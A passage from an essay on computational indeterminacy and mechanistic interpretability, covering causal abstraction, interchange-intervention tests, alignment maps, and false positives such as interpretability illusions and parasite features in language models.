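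Devices with continuous values have the same problem. Suppose a box's output voltage is always the sum of its two input voltages, so that 1 volt and 2 volts produce 3 volts. The box adds if the voltages stand for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but it multiplies if they stand for powers of ten, because the inputs are then 10 and 100 and the output is 1,000. Fresco and colleagues find a real case in the locust, where a neuron that detects approaching objects combines signals in a way that one can describe as adding numbers or as multiplying them by adding their logarithms.

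The ambiguity can also come from how one groups the physical states. In an example adapted from Shagrir, a device has three voltage ranges, low (1–3), middle (3–5) and high (6–10). Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low one, and every other pair gives a middle one. The device computes OR if middle is grouped with high as 1, and AND if middle is grouped with low as 0. High is 1 and low is 0 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, therefore treat grouping states and interpreting the groups as separate sources of indeterminacy. Grouping seems the more serious problem for anyone who believes in a single algorithm, since it changes which physical differences matter to the computation.

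### Ways of settling which computation it is

One proposal, which Fresco and colleagues attribute to Shagrir and others, is that what a system's physical states represent determines what it computes. If the gate's high voltage represents truth, the gate computes AND. But this proposal requires a theory of what makes a physical state represent one thing and not another, and philosophers don't agree on one.

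Fresco and Miłkowski's *Mechanistic computational individuation without biting the bullet* singles out Joe Dewhurst for discussing the problem directly. According to Fresco and colleagues, he prefers to stay with the physical facts, so what a gate computes depends on its specific input and output voltages. This removes the ambiguity but has serious drawbacks. An electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one no longer compute the same function, and neither do two electrical AND gates that work at different voltages. But two physically identical gates do compute the same function, even if one serves as AND and the other as OR. Applied to networks, the proposal would make the exact activations part of the algorithm, so even rescaling a unit would produce a new algorithm.

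Fresco and colleagues accept the indeterminacy, but argue that anyone who says a neuron computes AND rather than OR must justify that choice by looking beyond the neuron's own inputs and outputs, for instance at the neighbouring cells. They reject saying that it computes "either AND or OR" because, although that description predicts the behaviour correctly, settling for it would end the inquiry too soon.

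Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, argues that a system has a unique computational identity once the context supplies a labelling scheme, which is a way of regarding the system as a computer. A system can perform several computations at once only under several schemes. In *Computation in Context* (2024), he extends this answer to Putnam's problem. He argues that even if every system implements every computation under some scheme, the claim that a system implements a particular computation under a particular scheme is still fully substantive.

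Curtis-Trudel's argument defends computational explanation well, but it only partly supports the claim that a network runs one algorithm. It gets a unique answer by asking which algorithm a system runs under a given scheme. If the scheme comes from the researcher's purposes, then the algorithm is relative to those purposes. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, says that computational descriptions are interpretations we adopt for practical reasons. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, explains why many philosophers want more than that. Cognitive science treats computation as part of how the mind works, which seems to call for an objective notion of computation in physical systems. Curtis-Trudel's argument would support the full claim about networks only if the network itself supplied the scheme.

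### How the arguments apply to trained networks

An artificial network is an unusually good test case. Its designers chose the architecture, the weights are on file, and a researcher can run any input, read every activation and overwrite any of them. The arguments about the rock and the wall therefore do not undermine claims about which algorithm a network runs, because anyone who matches its activations to an algorithm on one input can check the match on other inputs, and on combinations of activations that no input produces.

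Brains raise a further difficulty. Fresco and colleagues cite Daniel Dennett's remark that in a brain it may be unclear whether a change in temperature counts as input or as interference, because there is no designer to ask. A network's designers chose what counts as its input. Conventions also settle what its inputs and outputs stand for. Engineers decided which voltages represent which digits, and the training data pair particular images with particular answers. Someone could relabel all of these, but people studying the network have no reason to.

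The hidden activations have no such labels. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is 1 if an image contains whiskers, y is 1 if it contains pointed ears, and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 if not, and the next unit answers "cat" when it receives 1. We can say that the network checks whether both features are present, or that it checks whether either is missing and answers "cat" if neither is. This is the AND/OR ambiguity again, but most people would call these one algorithm with a renamed variable. A defender of the one-algorithm view can agree without giving up that view.

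Different groupings matter more, and here the rest of the network often provides the extra step that Fresco and colleagues ask for. If the three-range device is part of a network and its output v goes only to a unit that computes ReLU(v − 5), that unit gives zero for both low and middle values. Only the difference between high and not-high then affects later units, so AND is the better description. If another unit also receives v and computes ReLU(3 − v), the network uses the difference between low and middle too, and neither two-valued description is complete. Similarly, if earlier units turn numbers into logarithms and later units turn the sum of those logarithms back into an ordinary number, it is natural to say that the network multiplies.

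Input memories are a harder problem, because ordinary networks contain them. In the network that computes 2x+2 by doubling first, the middle activation is 2, 4, 6 or 8 for the inputs 1 to 4, so it records which input arrived. A needlessly roundabout algorithm for the same function squares the input, takes the square root, doubles it and adds 2. A researcher can match the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16. If the input is 1 and the researcher forces the middle activation to 8, the network outputs 10. If the researcher runs the algorithm on 1 and replaces the square with 16, the result is √16 × 2 + 2, which is also 10. The other substitutions also give matching outputs.

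The counterfactuals all hold for the claim that this network squares its input, though hardly anyone would say that it does. Requiring separate parts doesn't exclude the claim, because there is only one intermediate value. Knowing the exact weights doesn't help either, since both sides already agree about them. The natural objection is that the matching is contrived, but Chalmers declined to rely on that kind of complaint against Putnam. The example isn't unusual, since a theorem about tests that swap internal values shows that nearly any algorithm fits when there are no limits on the matching.

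Because of ReLU, a layer can have the same activations for two different inputs, so not every layer is an input memory. If an algorithm's intermediate values at that point must differ for those inputs, the algorithm can't match the layer, however contrived the matching. Networks therefore rule out some algorithms, but the more information a layer preserves, the fewer it can rule out this way.

Chalmers's requirement of separate parts might work better in larger networks, where an algorithm can have several variables at once, but the result depends on what counts as a part. Units are the obvious choice, but Williams and colleagues note that single units often respond to several unrelated properties of the input. This has led researchers to look for variables in directions, which are weighted combinations of many units' activations. For example, suppose two units have the activations u = p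 + q and v = p − q. Neither unit holds p on its own, but (u + v)/2 equals p and (u − v)/2 equals q, and a researcher can change p while keeping q fixed by adjusting both units together. This layer carries u and v but not p and q if each variable needs its own unit, and it carries both pairs if weighted combinations are allowed.

If the network's next step applies ReLU to each unit's activation separately, u and v describe that step more simply, because ReLU(p + q) depends on p and q together. If the next step only adds and multiplies by constants, the two pairs work equally well. Requiring each variable to be a single unit would exclude many of the algorithms that interpretability researchers propose, but accepting any combination of activations would allow the squaring example again. Researchers therefore have to decide which combinations can count as variables before they test whether a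 network implements an algorithm.

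## Testing for an algorithm by swapping internal values

A researcher who has picked an algorithm and guessed which of a network's activations hold the algorithm's variables can start by checking that the activations match the variables on ordinary inputs. A match is weak evidence, because an activation can correlate with a variable without affecting the output. A more informative test is to change the activation and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The usual way to do this is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records an internal value, then runs the network on another input, the base, puts the recorded value in the same place, and lets the run finish.

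Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a general theory on changes of this kind. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable has a rule that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place. One can change the network and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or translate the change first and then make it in the algorithm. Writing N for the network, A for the algorithm, x for the input, i for the change and τ for the translation, the condition is

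τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), τ(i))

for every input and every change that has a translation.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a swap can count against a plausible algorithm. A network takes two positive numbers, x and y. Its three hidden units compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y), and it outputs half their sum, which is always the larger input. For 3 and 5, the units are 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5. They present an abstraction of the network in which it checks which number is larger and then returns that number, with the first two units holding the result of the check. This algorithm fails a swap with 3 and 5 as the base and 9 and 2 as the source. The first number is larger in the source, so the algorithm predicts that the base run will return its own first number, 3. But the swap sets the first two units to 7 and 0, and the network outputs (7 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7.5. These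 units carry the size of the difference as well as its direction, and the output depends on both.

### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tried the test on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is a row of four objects, each represented by a list of random numbers. The right answer is "true" if the first two objects match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a small network with three hidden layers until it made no mistakes, and compared it with three algorithms:

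- "Both relations" works out whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the two results.
- "Left relation" works out only whether the first pair matches, and does everything else in one final step.
- "First argument" copies the first object into its only intermediate variable and leaves all the work to the final step.

All three algorithms give the right answer for every input, but they predict different results for swaps. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C) and the source is (D, D, E, F). The source's first pair matches, so copying the left relation from the source into the base makes both of the base's pairs count as matching, and the answer changes from "false" to "true". Copying only the first object turns the base into (D, B, C, C), and the answer stays "false".

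Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. An IIA of 100% on all possible swaps corresponds to an exact match, and a lower score to an approximate one. However, the score depends on the mix of swaps, and guessing gives about 50% on this task. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction requires choosing a measure of distance between states, a probability for each kind of change, a way of summarising the distances, and a cut-off, so whether a network "approximately implements" an algorithm depends on all four choices.

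### Searching for the variables

The researcher also has to decide what to swap. Another small network from the work on distributed representations computes AND for two inputs, x and y, that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold roughly 0.94x − 0.34y and 0.34x + 0.94y, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. If the first unit held x and the second held y, copying the first unit's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should give "true". After this swap, the units actually hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

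The swaps go as predicted for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answered "false" would get 12 of the 16 right.

The AND algorithm does fit this network, but each of its variables is spread across both units. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, then 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ equals y, apart from rounding. A researcher can calculate these two quantities in both runs, copy x from the source to the base, and convert back to h₁ and h₂ before the run continues. All 16 swaps then give the predicted result. The conversion from h₁ and h₂ to x and y is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that parts of them can represent an algorithm's variables. This map is linear because each new quantity is a weighted sum of activations, and it rotates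 the axes by 20 degrees.

In larger networks nobody can find the right rotation by inspection. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns one:

1. Choose a layer, and choose how many of the rotated quantities will stand for each variable.
2. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would output after the swap.
3. Rotate the layer's activations in both runs, copy the quantities that stand for the variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the base run finish.
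4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output comes closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs.

The network's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from the rotation. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 units in each layer and eight rotated quantities per variable. Each figure is the best of three searches, measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation.

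| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left relation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First argument | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Assigning whole units to the variables worked less well for "both relations". An exhaustive search through groups of neighbouring units scored at most 0.60 in any layer, and the assignment of whole units closest to the learned rotation scored at most 0.73. Learning a rotation therefore revealed something that searching unit by unit had missed. Judging by the scores, the network also seems to work out both relations by the first layer and has presumably merged them by the third.

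The 0.90 entry is probably low because the search missed a good rotation. Whatever stands for the left relation in "both relations" can also stand for it in "left relation", so a rotation that works perfectly for the first algorithm should also work for the second. Distributed alignment search can show that a match exists, but a low score does not rule one out.

A high score also needs careful interpretation. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". An algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, reached an IIA of 100%. But they could divide the part that stood for "taxi implies car" almost perfectly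 into two parts, one for each word. Copying both words from the source has the same effect as copying the relation between them, so the network may keep the two words and compare them later. They ran the same check on the equality network and found no sign of the first object inside the left relation, with an IIA of 51%.

### Two algorithms that pass the same test

A swap can't distinguish the algorithms 2x+2 and 2(x+1) when the whole computation passes through one number. Consider a network whose only hidden unit doubles the input and whose output unit adds 2. If its hidden value is replaced with the one from another input x′, the network outputs 2x′ + 2. The same swap gives the algorithm 2x+2 the intermediate value 2x′, so it predicts 2x′ + 2. It gives the algorithm 2(x+1) the intermediate value x′ + 1, so it predicts 2(x′ + 1), which is the same number. With 1 as the base input and 4 as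 the source, all three give 10.

Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100%, and more swaps will not distinguish them. The hidden unit is the only route from input to output, so replacing its value with the one it takes on x′ has the same effect as running the network on x′ from the start. The swap only tests the input-output function again. Any algorithm that computes the same function and sends everything through one variable will pass, as the roundabout squaring algorithm did.

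A defender of the one-algorithm view can reply that 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are the same algorithm with the intermediate value in different units. This is reasonable, but it gives up the textbook example of two algorithms for one function. The reply also doesn't help with networks with more than one hidden unit, where algorithms that make different predictions can both be right. Suppose one hidden unit computes x + 2, another copies x, and the output is their sum, 2x + 2. One algorithm computes x + 2 and then adds the original input. Another computes 2x + 2 as its intermediate value and returns it. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, the first algorithm predicts 6 + 1 = 7, and the second predicts 10.

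The network passes both tests. For the first algorithm, the researcher swaps the unit that holds x + 2, which leaves the activations at 6 and 1, and the output is 7. For the second, the researcher converts the layer's two activations to their sum and difference. The sum is 4 in the base and 10 in the source, and the difference is 2 in both. Swapping the sum and converting back gives activations of 6 and 4, so the output is 10. Both alignment maps are linear, and the network passes both tests for every pair of inputs. The different predictions do not conflict because each algorithm has its own alignment map, which determines what the researcher swaps.

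### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. Linear maps are a common choice, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. If any invertible function can serve as an alignment map, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The assumptions are:

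1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. No two inputs ever produce the same activations across a whole layer.
3. From every layer, the network can still reach every output, given suitable activations there.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own in the right order, with at least one spare unit in every layer.
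5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The abstraction covers the values that researchers use in practice, which are those that can come from actual runs, including runs with earlier swaps. The theorem requires the spare unit, so it does not apply to the network with a single hidden number. The two algorithms are indistinguishable in that network too, but for a simpler reason.

The proof builds an alignment map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many states of a layer can arise in these runs. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can rewrite each of these states as a list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole state. The number assigned to a variable therefore determines that variable's value, and the spare number preserves information about everything that came before.

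After a swap, the number for the variable comes from the source, while the spare number still identifies the base. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can be built to convert it back into unused activations that make the rest of the network output what the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because a network's output changes continuously with its activations, there are uncountably many of them, enough to give each mixture different activations and keep the map invertible.

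In the hierarchical equality task, suppose the base is again (A, B, C, C) and the source is (D, D, E, F). For "first argument", the map converts the mixture into activations from which the network answers "false". For "left relation", a different map converts the same mixture into activations from which the network answers "true". The network's later layers contribute very little to either result, because the map in effect looks up the algorithm's answer and leaves them only to output it.

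This resembles Putnam's grouping of a rock's states, except that here all the required swaps have the right effects. So a match can pass every swap and still be contrived. Without a limit on the maps, a network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its function that can fit inside it. The claim that it runs only one of them would then be false, and knowing that it implements a given algorithm would add almost nothing to knowing its function.

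### Learned maps

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn these maps, because proving that the maps exist does not show that anyone could find them. They compared maps that assign whole units to variables, linear maps, and non-linear maps. Each non-linear map was a small neural network whose calculation can run backwards. They tested every map on swaps that were not used to train it.

On hierarchical equality, the linear maps gave much the same pattern as before, with the two algorithms based on relations fitting poorly in the third layer. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The apparent location where the network merges the two relations therefore depended partly on the use of linear maps.

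Non-linear maps also fitted small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The best of five attempts reached an IIA of over 80% for "both relations". Geiger and colleagues had applied linear maps to random networks that got 50% of answers right. They couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, only in those whose hidden layer was far larger than the input. They took this as evidence that the method can't create new behaviour out of random structure. The non-linear results show that this conclusion depends on the kind of map.

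A network can fit an algorithm for a task it can't do. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Every scored run in this experiment included a swap, and the map helps to determine the activations that follow a swap. If random activations still contain enough information about the input, a powerful map can therefore do much of the task itself.

The same thing happened with language models. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then returns the other name. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

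Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with trained models of every size, though less accurately for those with 31 million and 70 million weights. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% accuracy. Because untrained models did better than the small trained ones, the lower accuracy for the small trained models does not show that the test detects an inability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the small models' activations may bunch together late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

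The IIA for "first argument" was the one exception to the general success. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. The network does not seem to have discarded the first object, because no two inputs had the same activations in samples of 1,280,000 inputs, repeated with ten random seeds. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps exceeded 99% on those swaps, but when trained on the full set of 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on. The most likely explanation is that the map the theorem describes is too complicated for the networks used as maps.

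Their measurements of the closest pairs of inputs in a large sample suggest why. Among the original inputs, the closest pair that agreed on both relations was about half as far apart as the closest pair that did not. That ratio fell to about a twentieth in the network's first layer and about a forty-fifth in the third. Training had moved inputs with the same relations but different objects closer together. That is a real difference between the algorithms, because a map has to undo this change to recover the first object but not to recover the relations. A defender of the one-algorithm view could fairly count it as evidence for the relations, but it only concerns how easy a variable is to find, and a bigger map might find the first object too.

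### Limits on the maps

One response is to require a map to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues agree that the map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting, meaning it fits the known cases without capturing anything that applies to others. Their theorem does not show that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. But the maps they learned did work on new swaps, at least when those swaps resembled the ones in training. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences.

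When the names used for training and testing were completely different, none of the maps tested worked for the random version of the model with 410 million weights. For the trained version, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the best evidence for keeping the swap test, because the test distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. The experiment doesn't show whether the test can distinguish two algorithms for the same task, because it tested only one algorithm.

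Another task compared two algorithms on networks trained to use one of them. Let p, q and r each be true if a given pair of objects matches. The expressions "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" are always equal, so they describe two algorithms for one function, just as 2x+2 and 2(x+1) do. Each algorithm has two intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues assigned these variables to particular units in the second layer, then trained some networks to pass swap tests for the first algorithm and others to pass them for the second.

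With linear maps, only the algorithm a network was trained for fitted perfectly in the second layer. The other algorithm reached an IIA of about 75% in the networks trained for the first algorithm and about 65% in those trained for the second. With non-linear maps, the gap between the two algorithms almost disappeared in the networks trained for the first, and both fitted perfectly in those trained for the second.

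The rival algorithm could fit only because the layer kept more information than it needed. Suppose the layer had held only the values of "p and q" and "q and r". Both are false whenever q is false, so in those cases the layer would hold no information about p or r. A test of "q and (p or r)" might start from a base run where q is false and swap in a true value of q from another run. The algorithm then predicts "true" if p or r is true in the base run and "false" otherwise, but no map could recover from the layer which case applies. Since non-linear maps got the answers right, the layer must have kept some information about p and r even when q was false.

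The traces need not affect the network's output until an alignment map converts them into activations that do. A more promising restriction than simplicity for its own sake may therefore be to count a variable only if the rest of the network uses it in ordinary runs. An IIA score does not enforce this, because it is computed from the output after the map has intervened.

Most researchers restrict the maps to linear ones instead. The theorem's construction then fails, because how a linear map treats ordinary states determines how it treats their mixtures. Another reason to favour linear maps is that each layer of the network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. The experiments with built-in algorithms also support the restriction, though less than they seem to, because the training assigned each variable to whole units, an arrangement that linear maps can find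 easily. A network could encode its algorithm's variables non-linearly, and the linear test might then reject the right algorithm.

Non-linear encodings may be common. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, and that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store the sequence non-linearly. Even when linear maps work, they can allow more than one answer, as in the network that adds x + 2 to x.

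Results from different stages of training give some support to using linear maps, but they aren't conclusive. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once training had finished. In the small equality networks, too, simpler maps fitted better as training went on. These results may mean that training brings the algorithm into a form that a simple map can find. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps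 can learn part of the task.

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed by memorising labels, while a weak one can miss information that the activations contain. They proposed measuring how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, penalising it for the length of its description, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. None of these proposals established how much complexity is too much.

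Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow in a swap test. A researcher with good reason to think that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly can use linear maps. Other researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. The swap test alone can't provide good reason to think the encoding is linear, because its result depends on which maps the researcher allowed.

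## False positives in value-swapping tests on language models

Requiring alignment maps to be linear blocks the construction that fits any algorithm to any network, but a linear map can still pass a swap test for the wrong reason. The swap may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary runs, activating a path from input to output that the network does not otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called such results "interpretability illusions".

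### A swap that opens a new route

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, so only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit varies with the input but cannot affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so they call it dormant.

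Suppose a researcher swaps the sum of the first two units and leaves their difference alone, using 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. In the base run the units hold 1, 0 and 1. The sum becomes 5 while the difference stays at 1, so the first two units change to 3 and 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been swapped. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that the first two units carry x to the output, although neither does so in an ordinary run.

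Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name task from the Pythia experiments. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to pick the other name. A block of 3,072 units in layer 8, between the two groups of heads, did not seem to contribute much. The block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected from the output.

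They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that holds the name's position, first in this block and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
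|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the main later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the block, swapping one direction had a sizeable effect, but swapping everything, including that direction, did not have the expected effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. Makelov and colleagues accept the direction in the residual stream as a genuine representation of the name's position and reject the one in the block. In a separate calculation, they replaced the block's weights with random numbers and the search found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction doesn't depend on anything the block learned.

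The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping the value along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues connect this with ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one weight matrix. Other researchers had noticed that ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35, its edits closely resemble interventions on a single direction that depend heavily on a disconnected part, so a successful edit achieves its aim of changing the model but is poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

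### Two standards of faithfulness

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because the third unit in the copying network also fails it. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the removal leaves only the part of each direction that lies along (0, 2, 1). For the third unit, that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it with 1 as the base and 5 as the source gives 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the third unit's effect would be classed as illusory.

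This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the shortened vector as it is, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. They say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but rescaling the vector to length one brings the output back to 5. The test still fails to single out the mixture of the first two units in this network. With rescaling, the mixture also gives 5, and without it, the mixture gives 2.6 and so looks less illusory than the third unit. GPT-2's block has 768 outputs instead of one, so rescaling does not automatically restore the effect there, and the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is more informative.

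They argue more generally that inputs change a layer's activations along certain directions, and later layers need not respond to those directions. Even a genuine variable will usually have a disconnected part. A large disconnected part is therefore a reason to suspect an illusion, but an illusion can't be defined as having one.

The two groups also mean different things by a faithful explanation. For Makelov and colleagues, a direction is faithful if the model uses it in its own computation. Wu and colleagues judge an algorithm by its IIA, and treat it as a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the swaps performed if the IIA is 100%. By their standard, an IIA of 4.2% in the block is a failure to find anything. They got about the same figure in the block, and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several heads together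 signal the name's position, so one component that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

Wu and colleagues object to the experiment on facts because the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction then only has to match a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and any model that gives that answer matches that algorithm.

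Both groups make concessions that matter for the one-algorithm view. Makelov and colleagues admit that it is hard to define the "ground truth" explanation an illusion departs from. They show that rotating the axes of the copying network's hidden layer gives the suspicious mixture the role of the third unit. They also grant that GPT-2's block might contain two signals about the name's position that cancel out, and that the swap might disturb only one of them. They find this less likely because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and because every block between the two groups of heads would probably contain such a pair.

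Wu and colleagues say the copying network can compute x as x − x + x, so the input can be found in two places. They expect complex models to have several fully correct abstractions, and say that the framework "cannot determine structural equivalence between objects". On their account, a successful swap test identifies an algorithm that matches the network under those swaps, which may not be the algorithm the network runs.

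### Joining unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader class of false positives that doesn't require a disconnected direction. A discriminative direction in a layer's activations separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. Moving the activations along a steering direction changes the output predictably, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one. A parasite feature is a supposed variable that an alignment map creates by joining a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction.

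One thought experiment begins with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's output stays the same on every input. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, and a value swap using that map will then make the subject's gender change the verb from "is" to "are".

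For an example with made-up numbers, let g be the gender neuron's value, −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and let n be the model's position along the steering direction. Suppose n is −3 for every singular subject. Suppose also that the model writes a singular verb when n is below −1 and a plural one when n is above 1. An invertible linear alignment map can re-express g and n as g and n − 3g. For "the man", n − 3g is −3 + 3 = 0. Copying g = +1 from "the woman" while keeping n − 3g at 0 gives n = 3, so the model writes a plural verb. Swapping g between two masculine subjects changes nothing, because both have the same g.

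A rotation can't do this here. It preserves lengths, so it can add at most half the difference in g to n. That moves n from −3 to −2, and the verb stays singular. A general linear map can amplify a small difference in one direction into a large movement in another.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three conditions. The layer must have a discriminative direction that separates the classes cleanly, and it must have a steering direction that isn't parallel to it. The third condition concerns distances:

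gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × margin)

The gap is the smallest distance between any input's activations and the steering threshold, and the reach is the largest distance of any activations from zero along the steering direction. The spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. The two classes lie on opposite sides of zero along that direction, and every input is further from zero than the margin. The map multiplies differences along the discriminative direction by some factor and adds the result along the steering direction. If the inequality holds, there is a factor large enough that every swap between classes crosses the threshold and small enough that no swap within a class does. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but the classes must be much further apart because a rotation can't amplify differences.

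The proof also requires the network's ordinary outputs to match the algorithm's. A swap within a class leaves the output unchanged, so the result is correct only if the original output was correct. This affects how much each of the paper's two main experiments shows.

### Gender and verb number

In the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues tried to fit a deliberately absurd algorithm to pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights. The algorithm gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, so it continues "the woman next to the counter" with "are".

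The maps were only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each one rotates the whole list of activations, applies an invertible linear map to the first two of the resulting quantities, and leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher then swaps only the first quantity. Swapping gender with these maps reliably pushed pythia-1b towards the intended verb form on sentences not used in training, and did so more strongly than swapping with rotations alone.

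Other models gave mixed results. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended form by about 17 with the more flexible map and 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 and 13, so the extra flexibility gave no advantage. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may be finding parasites in that model, but leave the question open.

However, the gender algorithm is not a full causal abstraction of these models. Without a swap, a competent model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter", while the algorithm gives "are". Comparing ordinary outputs would therefore be enough to reject the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues handled this by training swaps between subjects of the same gender to leave the verb unchanged, which tests whether gender can control the verb, not whether the whole algorithm fits. The experiment is still good evidence that one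 property can easily be made to control an unrelated one. They also made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama3.1-8b classified it as positive or negative.

### The carry digit

The second case involves the school method for adding two-digit numbers. This algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and an intermediate variable records whether to carry a one. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed it as a plausible account of how a language model adds, though there are other accounts. Ordinary outputs can't reveal the false positive, because the algorithm predicts them correctly.

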